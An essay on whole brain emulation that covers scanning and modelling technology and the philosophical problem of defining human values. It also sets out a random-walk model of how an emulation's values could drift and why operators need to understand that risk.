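# Keeping human values intact in whole brain emulation, and what the people who run emulations must understand

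## What whole brain emulation is and where the call for informed operators began

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software, in enough detail that the resulting model thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Some people who worry about advanced AI favor the idea because an emulation would start out with a human's values, which engineers do not yet know how to write into a machine they design themselves. But the emulation might not keep those values. A faulty scan could change them, and so could long experience in an unfamiliar world, competition among copies, or attempts to make the emulation more intelligent. Such a change counts as value drift when the person's earlier values would not have endorsed it. Keeping the values intact therefore depends a good deal on the operators, who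 are the people who scan, build, run, alter or regulate emulations, and possibly emulations that do such work themselves.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote after a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces its internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail.

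They put this formally in a footnote. Suppose a brain has state x(t) at time t and receives inputs I. One rule, f, gives the next state, and another, g, gives the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. Read strictly, this definition rules out brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in a brain. An emulation may then decide differently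 from the original on a given day, as long as the original might have made the same decision.

An example from the field's most recent survey shows why a system's internal workings matter. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The same problem arises with values, because a diary model can repeat its author's principles and still contain nothing that would settle a dilemma the author never wrote about.

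Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. The lowest levels are a parts list and a complete scan. The next are a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, and then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual brain emulation" is higher still, and resembles the original brain more than it resembles any other. Beyond that they list consciousness and personal identity, which they mostly leave alone as too hard to test. The individual level is the one that matters for keeping a person's values, but its criterion requires only correct responses and most of the person's memories and skills. It does not mention values. Values might well be preserved with everything else, but a copy could be closer to its original than to anyone else alive and still care about different things.

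### From a living brain to a running model

The 2008 roadmap lists three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work slightly differently and add a step that must happen while the brain is still alive.

That step is recording activity. Electrodes detect individual nerve impulses to the millisecond but sample only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Optical methods follow far more neurons at once, using fluorescent molecules that light up with activity. The most common optical method, calcium imaging, usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second and misses many single impulses. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes elsewhere. This tells them about causes, whereas passive recording gives only correlations. They use some of the recordings to help set the model's parameters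 and hold back the rest to test whether the model predicts activity it was not fitted to.

Mapping the wiring comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy shows shapes but very little chemistry, so it reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine a synapse's strength. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and keeps molecular labels in place.

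Finally, modellers write equations for every neuron and synapse and run them. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold; more complex ones track ion channels in separate parts of the cell. Synapses may stay fixed or change with experience according to plasticity rules, without which an emulation could not learn. The modellers then give the network a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

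Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. The rough consensus at their workshop was that levels four to six would be enough. These run from networks of spiking neurons to models that include the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Emulation depends on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that below some level the fine detail averages out and stops affecting behaviour. If no such level exists, they say, emulation is infeasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

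One hypothesis in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is that builders need little understanding of the brain as a whole. They could work from a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and thought would emerge even if no one could explain how. Builders would need to understand enough about function to know which data to collect and how to test the result. Even then, they could end up running a person's mind with no theory of why that person wants one thing rather than another. This is much of emulation's appeal to anyone who despairs of specifying human values by hand, and it is also the reason to worry about who runs the emulation.

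### The state of the technology

The table draws on both editions of the 2025 survey; the neuron counts come from the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recording | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten maps of whole nervous systems | about half of all neurons | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain | eye movement, response to moving scenery |
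| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete female brain, complete male brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands of neurons | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about a million cortical neurons | proof of concept |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex | tiny samples in clinical settings | proof of concept |

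The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Recording neural activity is harder because it requires a living brain, whereas tissue can be imaged under a microscope over years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain, single-neuron recording to stay out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone building a human emulation would then have to infer much of how its neurons behave from their structure, using relationships that researchers had worked out in worms, fish and flies.

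The bar for calling a model an "emulation" is lower than a newcomer might expect. The web edition requires a "minimal brain emulation" to have nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, neurons modeled at least as points, and a time step short enough to capture nerve impulses. (It defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons, while the longer edition uses 90%.) That summary does not include plasticity, so a model could meet the minimum and be unable to learn. The web edition treats faithfulness as a separate measurement.

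Since the survey, most of the news has come from work on flies. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites two connectomes, both published in journals in 2026, that join the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated fly body with the connectome built into its architecture, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that a connectome produced behaviour without training. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to emulating an insect.

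An animal's wiring seems to account for only some of its behaviour. The subtitle of *The cyborg fly* is "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins", and another 2026 title in its bibliography separates fly behaviours that emerge from the connectome from those that do not. Popular accounts have claimed more, and *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites an article in The Verge headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". Most current models also omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Drugs that act on these signals can change a person's mood and judgement, so the omission matters more for preserving values than for reproducing walking. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a connectome-based model of a primate on a ten-year horizon.

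Only rough estimates exist for the cost of emulating a human brain. The figures in this paragraph are one author's own estimates, made with an AI model's help and circulated in 2026. Scanning one human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to about $4 billion, with some 16,000 microscopes running for a year, but that assumes fast optics can be combined with a tissue preparation method that has so far worked only with slower instruments. It also assumes that AI will do the proofreading, which would take humans about 300 billion hours at three and a half hours per neuron. Running the emulation in real time would then require 10,000 to 40,000 data-centre chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. The middle estimate of 20,000 chips would cost around $40,000 an hour. Early emulations would run at roughly human speed, perhaps up to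 five times faster.

Memory determines the number of chips, since the machine must hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain needs one to three petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that is 12,500 to 37,500 chips. This is close to the 2026 range, but that estimate started from the same survey, so the match is not an independent check.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. The first operators would presumably come from this group. The field's main survey mentions easier alignment of AI with human values as one motive for the research, but excludes ethics and the preservation of personality from its scope.

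### Friendly AI and the exchange of 2010

The argument about operators started among people who were mainly interested in a different project, "Friendly AI". This is an older term, associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, for an AI built to act reliably on human values. Its advocates expected that the first AI able to improve itself would soon outstrip everyone else, so its goals would decide what happened next. Even without malice, an AI indifferent to people could cause disaster by using up what they need to live. A Friendly AI therefore had to have the right goals from the beginning and keep them through every improvement, and its designers would need an exact account of what humans value. No such account existed, and many people feared that somebody would build a powerful AI without one.

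In early 2010 a member of an online forum where people constantly discussed these ideas argued for developing emulation first. The world already has plenty of reasonably sane minds, the author wrote, and speeding some of them up looks easier than working out morality for a machine. The author compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI they believe to be Friendly, examine it as best they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they emulate a thousand leading engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople, and if a few turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can restrain them. Emulations would probably also gain power more slowly than a designed AI, leaving time to stop if things went wrong. The author admitted that an emulated sociopath might cause more suffering than an indifferent machine.

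The thousand emulations protect well against a few bad individuals, but less well against a change that affects all of them in the same way, such as one caused by an enhancement they all received.

Several readers objected that designed AI would arrive long before emulation. One reported that people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed that emulation first would probably be safer, but doubted that anyone should speed it up, partly because the neuroscience involved might help somebody build powerful AI sooner. Another critic objected that it is very hard to raise an emulation's intelligence step by step without affecting its preferences, and that nobody can hold constant something they do not understand. Operators could leave their emulations unimproved until a theory of human values existed, or they could improve them and accept a drift in values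 that nothing would later correct. Emulations might be useful as fast researchers on Friendly AI, but they could also help people build dangerous AI faster. Somebody would therefore have to manage the technology closely, which might be impossible once it had spread.

Another participant suggested that emulations could make possible a singleton, a single authority able to prevent rivals and enforce rules worldwide, which could then spend billions of subjective years on designing a safe AI. The critic accepted this on condition that the singleton managed to ban other uses. (On the 2026 estimate of speed, a single emulation would need two centuries to get through a thousand years of thought, so the plan now looks to depend on great numbers of copies or on much better hardware.)

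An advocate of emulation replied that such control would not be impossibly difficult. The first emulations would strain the hardware of their day and commercial use would lag by years, so a government would have time to see what was coming and clamp down. A running cost of $40,000 an hour, if anywhere near right, supports that part of the reasoning. The advocate concluded that whatever body had oversight must be "well informed enough to realize what they are dealing with" and sensible enough to deal with it properly, and that ensuring this was among the most important things anyone could do in the meantime.

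The call for informed operators took its final form in a parallel argument with a commenter who signed as andreas. The opposing side argued that values would drift even under a Friendly AI, since people really want the values they would have after becoming wiser, and that emulation "takes the guess work out" because people could be made smarter to see what they come to value. In reply, andreas wrote that people want their present preferences fulfilled, even though they cannot spell them out, and that without a theory of preference nobody could be confident that an enhancement would leave those preferences intact. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether "preference" meant a fixed standard that a person would endorse on full reflection or the changeable wants that people have now. In the end, andreas attributed the remaining disagreement to different views of how likely it was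 that anyone could use emulations safely and saw no way to settle it, but agreed on the need to ensure that "those involved in running uploads understand the problem of preserving human preference".

This was presented as agreement with something the other side had already said. The nearest earlier remark is the one about the regulator, but the restatement goes much further. It extends the duty from a government body to everyone who runs an emulation, and it changes what they have to know. An official could meet the original demand by understanding that emulations can multiply and work fast. To meet andreas's version, an operator would need some idea of how a person's values might be lost along the way, and the 2008 roadmap contains no guidance for builders on that subject. Neither party argued for the requirement at any length. The reply to andreas was that two people can agree on what to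 do without agreeing on the probability, followed by a request for the probability.

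## Deciding which values must be preserved

An operator who promises to keep someone's values intact has to say what would count as the same values later. Participants in a 2010 debate about emulation realized partway through that they had been using "preference" to mean two different things, and one of them proposed a name for each.

### Exact and complex preference

The critic of emulation used the notion of exact preference, which by definition never changes. It has little to do with what a person likes or wants at the moment, but it determines what those likes and wants ought to be and how they ought to change. The critic suggested thinking of it as the goal system that you would, on reflection and with more knowledge, consider best to give to a powerful AI. You may have no idea what your exact preference contains. The critic compared this to having a program's full source code but being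 unable to work out, in any reasonable time, everything the program will do.

The advocate of emulation had meant complex preference all along, which is the messy mix of wants, commitments and principles that a person has now and can report. These preferences change over a lifetime, and the person may be glad that they do. The advocate was content for even the preferences that guided the whole course of a life to change. One preference often changes because of another, but the advocate saw no reason to believe that tracing these changes back would lead to a fixed core. The preferences might instead change one another in a loop. Looking for a core might also alter it, because introspection changes the person who does it.

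An operator could not use either notion to tell growth from damage. Complex preference can be inspected, but it does not distinguish the two, since both are changes. Exact preference would distinguish them if anyone could read it. The advocate pointed out that people would need much of the theory that Friendly AI research was supposed to produce before they could judge emulation by exact preference, and the argument was about whether to wait for that theory.

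The other side partly answered this by arguing that even without knowing your exact preference, you know that moving away from it is bad by its own standard. The advocate agreed, provided that a complex preference can be represented exactly at all, but doubted that emulation would necessarily cause such a move. People's stated wants probably express their exact preference poorly. If an emulation's wants changed, it might be expressing the same exact preference more accurately, or it might have acquired a different one, and an observer couldn't tell which. The advocate would also have accepted a small loss if it prevented a catastrophe.

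### When two minds share a preference

Preserving values is also difficult because preferences refer to things in a person's picture of the world, and people revise that picture. A participant in the discussion asked whether a religious person with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the body after death in the hope of later revival. If the person cared about the fate of their soul, that preference now seems to refer to nothing. Friendly AI researchers called this the ontology problem. An emulation would face this problem early, because it would have to work out what "death" and "my body" mean for something that operators can pause and copy.

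The critic's solution compares agents' preferences without reference to the outside world. Two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done or thought in every epistemic state. An epistemic state here means everything that makes up a mind at a given moment, including what it knows about its own goals.

The questioner saw a problem. Imagine a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If I had everything in its mind, I would want paperclips too, and if it had everything in mine, it would want what I want, so it looks as though all agents share one preference. The critic replied that a person and a paperclip machine still disagree about what the machine should do when it is in one of its own states. So each agent judges the state without having to occupy it. The questioner's notation makes this clearer. Let J(A, C) stand for what agent A holds that an agent in state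 C should do. Then A and B have the same preference if

J(A, C) = J(B, C) for every state C.

The critic accepted this as an informal explanation and admitted that the technical statement needed work.

Under this definition, a person's beliefs can change while their preference stays the same. Someone who has lost their faith disagrees with their former self about whether souls exist, but if the two agree completely about what a believer should do and what an unbeliever should do, their preference has not changed. Likewise, an emulation could learn anything, including that it is an emulation, without its values drifting. The definition also suits a technology that copies minds without explaining them. The critic wanted to duplicate a preference, which does not require understanding it, and an exact copy of a mind automatically has the same preference.

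It doesn't help with extracting the preference from a brain. A scan cannot find J in the tissue, and asking people will not reveal it either, since it concerns what they would hold after unlimited reflection. The critic expected that no general procedure could decide whether two preferences match, although some special cases are easy, such as two copies of the same program. That would cover two copies of an emulation when an operator makes them, but only until they began to have different experiences. It would not cover the comparison that matters most, between a biological brain and its first emulation.

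The definition also needs a sharp boundary around the mind. The critic thought a whole emulated spaceship would meet this requirement but a brain would not, partly because people do some of their thinking with things outside their heads. An emulation sealed inside a virtual environment would have such a boundary, at least until it communicated with the outside world.

### Whether moral growth counts as drift

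The critic did not accept the advocate's claim that values would drift even under a Friendly AI. A fixed preference can favor progress in one direction and rule out others, and it can require that people make that progress by their own efforts, without being told the answer in advance. Similarly, a program's code stays the same while the program reaches states that nobody foresaw. On this view, if a woman wants at twenty to be more patient and is more patient at forty, she has changed as she wished and her values have not drifted.

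The advocate agreed that such a standard was possible but did not think moral progress depended on one. Human preferences had shifted over the centuries, and hardly anyone called that bad. Emulations could do the same by making their best guess at what they fundamentally want, changing themselves to fit it, and guessing again. The reply was that the first guess might be awful, and that the process might subtly alter the person making the guesses.

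The same question came up in 2025 in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post about emulation and AI alignment. The post's author remarked that people usually endorse the way their values change. A commenter attributed about 70% of this to tautology, since people judge the change by their current values. The commenter attributed another 20% to a habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% to a real tendency for the earlier self to have approved. The author replied that adults' values are much more stable than children's. The commenter still thought that adults' values change over decades and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

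The percentages are obviously guesses, but the point about tautology, which the critic had made in 2010, is good. Your past self would have wanted your preference to stay the same, whatever you think now. An emulation that says it is happy with what it has become would say so whether it had grown or drifted, so its contentment is weak evidence, and the operator needs the earlier person's verdict.

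That verdict can apply to a particular outcome or to a way of changing one's mind. People approve of a way of changing without knowing where it will lead when they start a philosophy degree or decide to have children. The advocate, in being open to changing preferences, was approving of a process. If exact preference includes this sort of approval, then growth through an approved process is not drift even on the critic's definition, and much of the 2010 dispute is resolved. It is unclear whether people's approval of such processes is definite enough for anyone to apply.

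### Extrapolated volition and its limits

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a paper on Friendly AI, proposed a way to work out what someone would approve of. It defines a person's extrapolated volition as what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for that box if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to extrapolate the volition of all humankind and act where the results agreed. An operator with a single emulation needs only the part about individuals.

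In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An examination of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of his hatred one day. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. A faithful emulation of Fred would still contain the hatred.

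Yudkowsky knew that the method becomes less reliable the further it goes. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" for how far the person contradicts themselves. His remedy was to trust distant future selves more when they forbid something than when they command it. For example, if our remote descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive could follow, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes now but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Where spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

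He was stricter about people. He thought they extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for those people's own good, so they should stop at the point where a friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should not override him. Human operators would have the same weaknesses, and far more power over an emulated Fred than any friend ever had.

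Sotala (2016) gives another reason for caution in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, arguing that a ranking of options is a poor definition of values. He cites an experiment in which three-year-olds pointed at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the other tray. They often pointed at the five anyway, so a record of their choices would show a preference for fewer treats. A ranking also omits the reasons behind a preference, so it cannot guide anyone in new circumstances. For example, American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. When aircraft made that absurd, Congress and the Supreme Court cut those rights back, which was sensible given why people had cared about owning land.

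Sotala proposes instead that values are concepts the brain has learned to associate with reward, so they carry a good or bad feeling that varies with the situation. When two such feelings conflict, people think the matter over until one side feels right, and the losing intuition may be weaker afterwards. If that intuition was also relevant to another dilemma, the order in which a person considered the two dilemmas could determine the outcome of both. So there may be no single set of values that a person would eventually reach. Sotala calls his definition preliminary and not yet specific enough to yield new predictions, so it only gives reason to suspect this.

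In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) concludes that people cannot forever aim at the self they would become under ideal conditions, and that they must create themselves, often here and now. The difficulty is deciding which conditions count as ideal. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Would an ideally informed altruist have read it? An altruist would see the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a source of insight afterwards. A person's present outlook is compatible with many ideal selves who disagree with one another, and the person can choose among them only from that outlook.

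### Three targets and one case

An operator still has to choose what to preserve. This could be the person's dispositions at the time of the scan, the conclusions they would reach after idealised reflection, or only their ability to keep reflecting well.

Suppose that when Marta is scanned, she would drop anything to help her brother and rarely thinks about strangers. Her emulation then runs for sixty subjective years at five times human speed, while her brother ages twelve years. By the end, she sends nearly all she earns to strangers and would let her brother lose his house before she cut the payments. She can defend these priorities and is not troubled by them.

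If the target is Marta's dispositions at the time of the scan, the operator has failed. This standard is the easiest to apply, because it requires no theory of reflection. It also protects her brother, who was counting on having his sister back. But an operator who enforced it for sixty years would have to interfere with ordinary learning, and would preserve Marta's mistakes along with her loyalties. Sotala calls this danger "value lock-in". The target is also ambiguous, because Marta's dispositions at the scan included dispositions to be moved by certain arguments and experiences. If those count, the target permits almost anything she could later have become.

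Under idealised reflection, the operator has to find out why Marta changed. Perhaps she used to believe that aid never reaches the people it is meant for, and discovered that it does, much as Fred learns which box holds the diamond. Or perhaps she had always admired people who treat everyone alike and was ashamed of her own partiality, which is closer to Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred. In both cases the original Marta would probably endorse the result. But she would probably be appalled if her feeling for her brother had faded over sixty years among colleagues without families, and she had found arguments for the change only afterwards. This target is useful because it lets the operator judge identical behaviour differently depending on its cause, but there may be no single answer for the operator to find. If one copy of Marta had started by thinking hard about poverty, and another had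 started by helping her brother through an illness, each might have ended with a settled view that the other thought wrong.

Whether Marta can still reflect well depends more on her condition than on her conclusions. The operator would want to know whether she can still put the case for family loyalty in a way that her former self would recognise, and feel some of its pull. The operator would also want to know whether she has argued with people who reject her view, whether a good enough argument would still bring her back, and whether anyone has tampered with her. A series of essays by Nora Ammann takes as a premise that some ways of changing a person's values are legitimate and others are not. She takes up this premise in the essay after *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), which starts from the claim that values are malleable.

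Marta would meet this target whether she became devoted to strangers or stayed as loyal as ever, so the operator need not know the right answer in advance. But a person can reflect carefully and still end up with monstrous values, and somebody has to decide what counts as reflecting "well". Carlsmith considers the idea that a persuader is suspect if it could have convinced you of anything. But people come to love their home town and relatives in much the same way. Had Marta grown up in another family, she would have been devoted to a different brother, so a test that strict would count against the loyalty the operator set out to protect.

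An operator could sensibly use different targets at different stages. At the moment of copying, Marta has had no time to grow, so any difference in her dispositions is an error and the strict standard is right. Once she is running, that standard hinders learning, and it is better to protect her ability to reflect. Guesses about idealised reflection could still justify a halt, in line with Yudkowsky's rule about distant selves, but they would not justify pushing her towards a conclusion. If there is good reason to think that the original Marta would be horrified, the operator should stop and investigate. This leaves the case where Marta changed through a process she approved of and arrived at a result she would have hated. Only she could say which should count for more, and she would have to say it before the scan.

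### Whether only an emulation could carry a person's values

If values are this entangled with the rest of a mind, they may only be preserved by preserving the whole mind. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends a version of this idea. It first argues that at least one kind of smarter agent can share a person's goals, because a faster emulation of you would be more capable than you are and would still care about your family and your projects.

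The author then separates what emulation is sufficient for from what it is necessary for. On sufficiency, the author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. A much stronger claim is that an emulation could act almost perfectly on the wishes its original had before the copying, which the author thinks is roughly true of some people but not others. On necessity, the milder claim is that building a smarter agent aligned with a particular person is very hard in practice unless it is built around an emulation of her. The extreme version is that a perfectly aligned successor could not be built any other way. The author finds even this fairly plausible, and gives it a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone.

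The author argues that a mind of limited size has to reason about its own errors, so its picture of the world includes itself, and values built on that picture will also refer to that mind. For example, the author wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. Values like this may be about as complicated as the mind that has them, in which case the only exact way to find out what they imply is to run the mind. The author concedes that an emulation of a like-minded friend might serve a truly selfless altruist just as well, but suspects that any two altruists would build slightly different ideal worlds.

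Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety and its philosophy, asked in the comments why the alternatives were impossible. He suspected the answer depended on a disputed question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. There may be facts about the right way to turn drives, feelings and conflicting intuitions into coherent preferences. If so, somebody could in principle discover them and write the preferences down without running the person. An emulation would then be the wrong successor for people who might lack the ability or motivation to discover those facts themselves. If there are no such facts, a person can only think until they make up their mind, and emulation may be the only way to do that. The author leaned towards this second possibility, but doubted that one person's values always settle in one place. Dai questioned whether anyone should base a safety plan on a philosophical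 assumption that nobody is likely to settle in time.

The author denied that the plan depended on it. Some emulations might work out what they ought to want even if others did not, and operators could choose the first few batches for philosophical competence. Dai replied that this would create opposition because such people would be unrepresentative, and much more likely to be atheists, for example. He also feared that flawed people might use the resources of whole galaxies cruelly or wastefully. The author thought that good government could deal with cruelty and was not very worried about wasting 10 or 20% of what was possible. Dai added that the scheme would suit some people's values badly, since some want power for themselves rather than for a copy, and others would be happy for a Friendly AI to arrange everything. He preferred a long pause in AI development to work on the philosophy,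 and called emulating carefully chosen people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier".

Dai's metaethical objection seems to me the strongest, but an operator can leave it unanswered. Even if only an emulation could carry all of a person's values, it might not keep them. The author expects an emulation that is made once and left alone to drift from the original person, and thinks it would have to keep studying her just to track her goals.

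### Values, consciousness and personal identity

People who ask whether an emulation is "really" Marta may be asking whether it has her values, whether it is conscious, or whether Marta has survived. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats consciousness and survival as separate problems, and both are separate from the problem of values.

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that behave identically, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade away while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that a system with the same causal organisation has the same conscious states. Other philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. The emulation would behave the same either way,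 so an operator who checks its values by what it says and does could approve one that feels nothing. This would matter a good deal on Sotala's account, because he defines the feelings attached to our values as subjective experiences. Taken literally, his definition implies that an emulation without experience would act on Marta's values but have none of its own.

A person can survive a change in their values, and their values can also continue in someone else after they die. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would presumably share all his values, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. He leans towards thinking that a scan that destroys the brain is a way of surviving, but he is unsure and says he would hesitate before undergoing one. Professional philosophers are divided on the closely related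 case of a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

A person can also survive the loss of their values. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone would survive even the replacement of their whole cognitive architecture, provided that the change was gradual and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. Those conditions allow the person's values to end up far from where they began. Marta's brother could therefore be right that he is talking to his sister but still misjudge what she would do for him.

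The two questions overlap when values refer to the person who holds them. If a scan left the original alive, there would be a biological Dave and a digital Dave, each wanting Dave's house and Dave's friends. Their values would be the same in the sense that each wants these things for himself, but opposed in the sense that only one of them can have the house. An operator would have to decide which sense to preserve, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps* acknowledges that shifting a person's values onto their emulation can fail when those values are closely tied to the particular person. Before her scan, Marta wanted to look after her brother herself. Her emulation could keep that wish unchanged, but if a future scanner left the original Marta alive, each of them would want to be the one who looks after him.

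## Working out how values could drift

Suppose an operator has decided what would count as keeping Marta's values, and then leaves her emulation running for years. Her values could gradually wander from that standard, in no particular direction, as she has unplanned experiences. In a world with many emulations, selection could also change the population's values while every individual's stayed the same, because some emulations made more copies of themselves than others. Wandering and selection would need different defences, and some defences against wandering would speed up selection.

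### Small changes that nobody reverses

The critic of emulation in the 2010 debate put the case for undirected drift in a few sentences. It has five steps:

1. A person's values contain a great deal of detail.
2. Losing even a small part of that detail is very bad by the standard of the person who had it.
3. A mind whose values have shifted slightly acts on the shifted values. It has no reason to go back, because going back would now look like a loss.
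4. The next shift is unrelated to the last one, so it does nothing to correct it.
5. The shifts therefore accumulate. After enough of them the future contains little that the original person wanted, although no single step looked alarming.

A system is stable around a point if it corrects small departures from that point, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. The critic thought that preferences are not stable in this sense once the changed mind is in charge. The loss would stop only when some later mind found a way, perhaps by building a Friendly AI, to make its own preference permanent rather than Marta's. At best, Marta could hope that this happened soon.

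A lot depends on the second step, where the critic assumed without argument that almost any drift in values would be ruinous. Everyday life suggests otherwise, since people who disagree about a great deal can live contentedly under the same government. But those people also restrain one another. The critic was worried about a mind that could reshape the world without anyone to restrain it, and a small difference in that mind's values might matter much more.

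The third step has exceptions. Someone who notices that she has become bitter may work hard to recover her old warmth, because she still values being the person she was. Marta's emulation could have the same wish and could check itself against letters Marta wrote before the scan. But it would have to notice the change first, and the wish to stay the same could also fade.

### How far random steps would go

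A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether anything corrects the shifts. Treat Marta's values as a position, and suppose that each shift moves it by a typical distance of 1 in a direction unrelated to earlier shifts. Such steps partly cancel, so the squares of the distances add up and the distances themselves do not. After n steps the typical distance D from the start is

D = √n

After 100 steps she is typically 10 units from where she started, compared with 100 if every step had gone in the same direction. If a descendant fixed its values permanently at step 25, those values would typically be 5 units from the starting point.

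Now suppose that before each step something removes 10% of the distance accumulated so far. Then

D²(next) = 0.9² × D²(now) + 1

This levels off when the pull removes as much as the step adds, at D² = 1/(1 − 0.81), which makes D about 2.3. Weaker pulls give the following results:

| Share of distance removed at each step | Typical distance after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100 |
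| 0.1% | 9.5 | 22 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A pull of 0.1% is hard to tell from no pull over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps it keeps Marta's values more than four times closer to where they began. An operator therefore couldn't learn from a short trial whether her values would stay within bounds over a long one.

The more detailed Marta's values are, the more ways they can change, and the less likely they are to return to what they were by chance. A random walk along a line keeps coming back to its starting point, but one with three or more independent directions may leave and never return.

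Real shifts would not all be independent. If Marta spends sixty years among colleagues without families, that may push her values the same way every year. A steady push of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 units after 100 steps, which is no more than chance produces. After 10,000 steps it adds up to 1,000 units, ten times as much as chance produces. A 10% pull would limit the drift from this push to one unit.

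### What could supply the pull

The advocate of emulation denied that anyone knew the pull was missing, and suggested keeping a large, diverse culture so that the group could correct individuals who went badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 emulations each take independent steps of size 1, and social pressure keeps them all near the group's average. Most of the steps cancel out, so the average moves only about 0.03 at a time, and the group needs about 100,000 steps to drift as far as one isolated emulation does in 100. Culture therefore slows the drift greatly but cannot stop it, because nothing holds the average in place.

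It also protects much less against influences that affect everyone. If all 1,000 emulations share a component of size 0.1 in each step, the group drifts the same distance in about 9,000 steps, and adding more members could not raise that number above 10,000. Copies of one person would be especially prone to this because they would tend to react alike to the same events.

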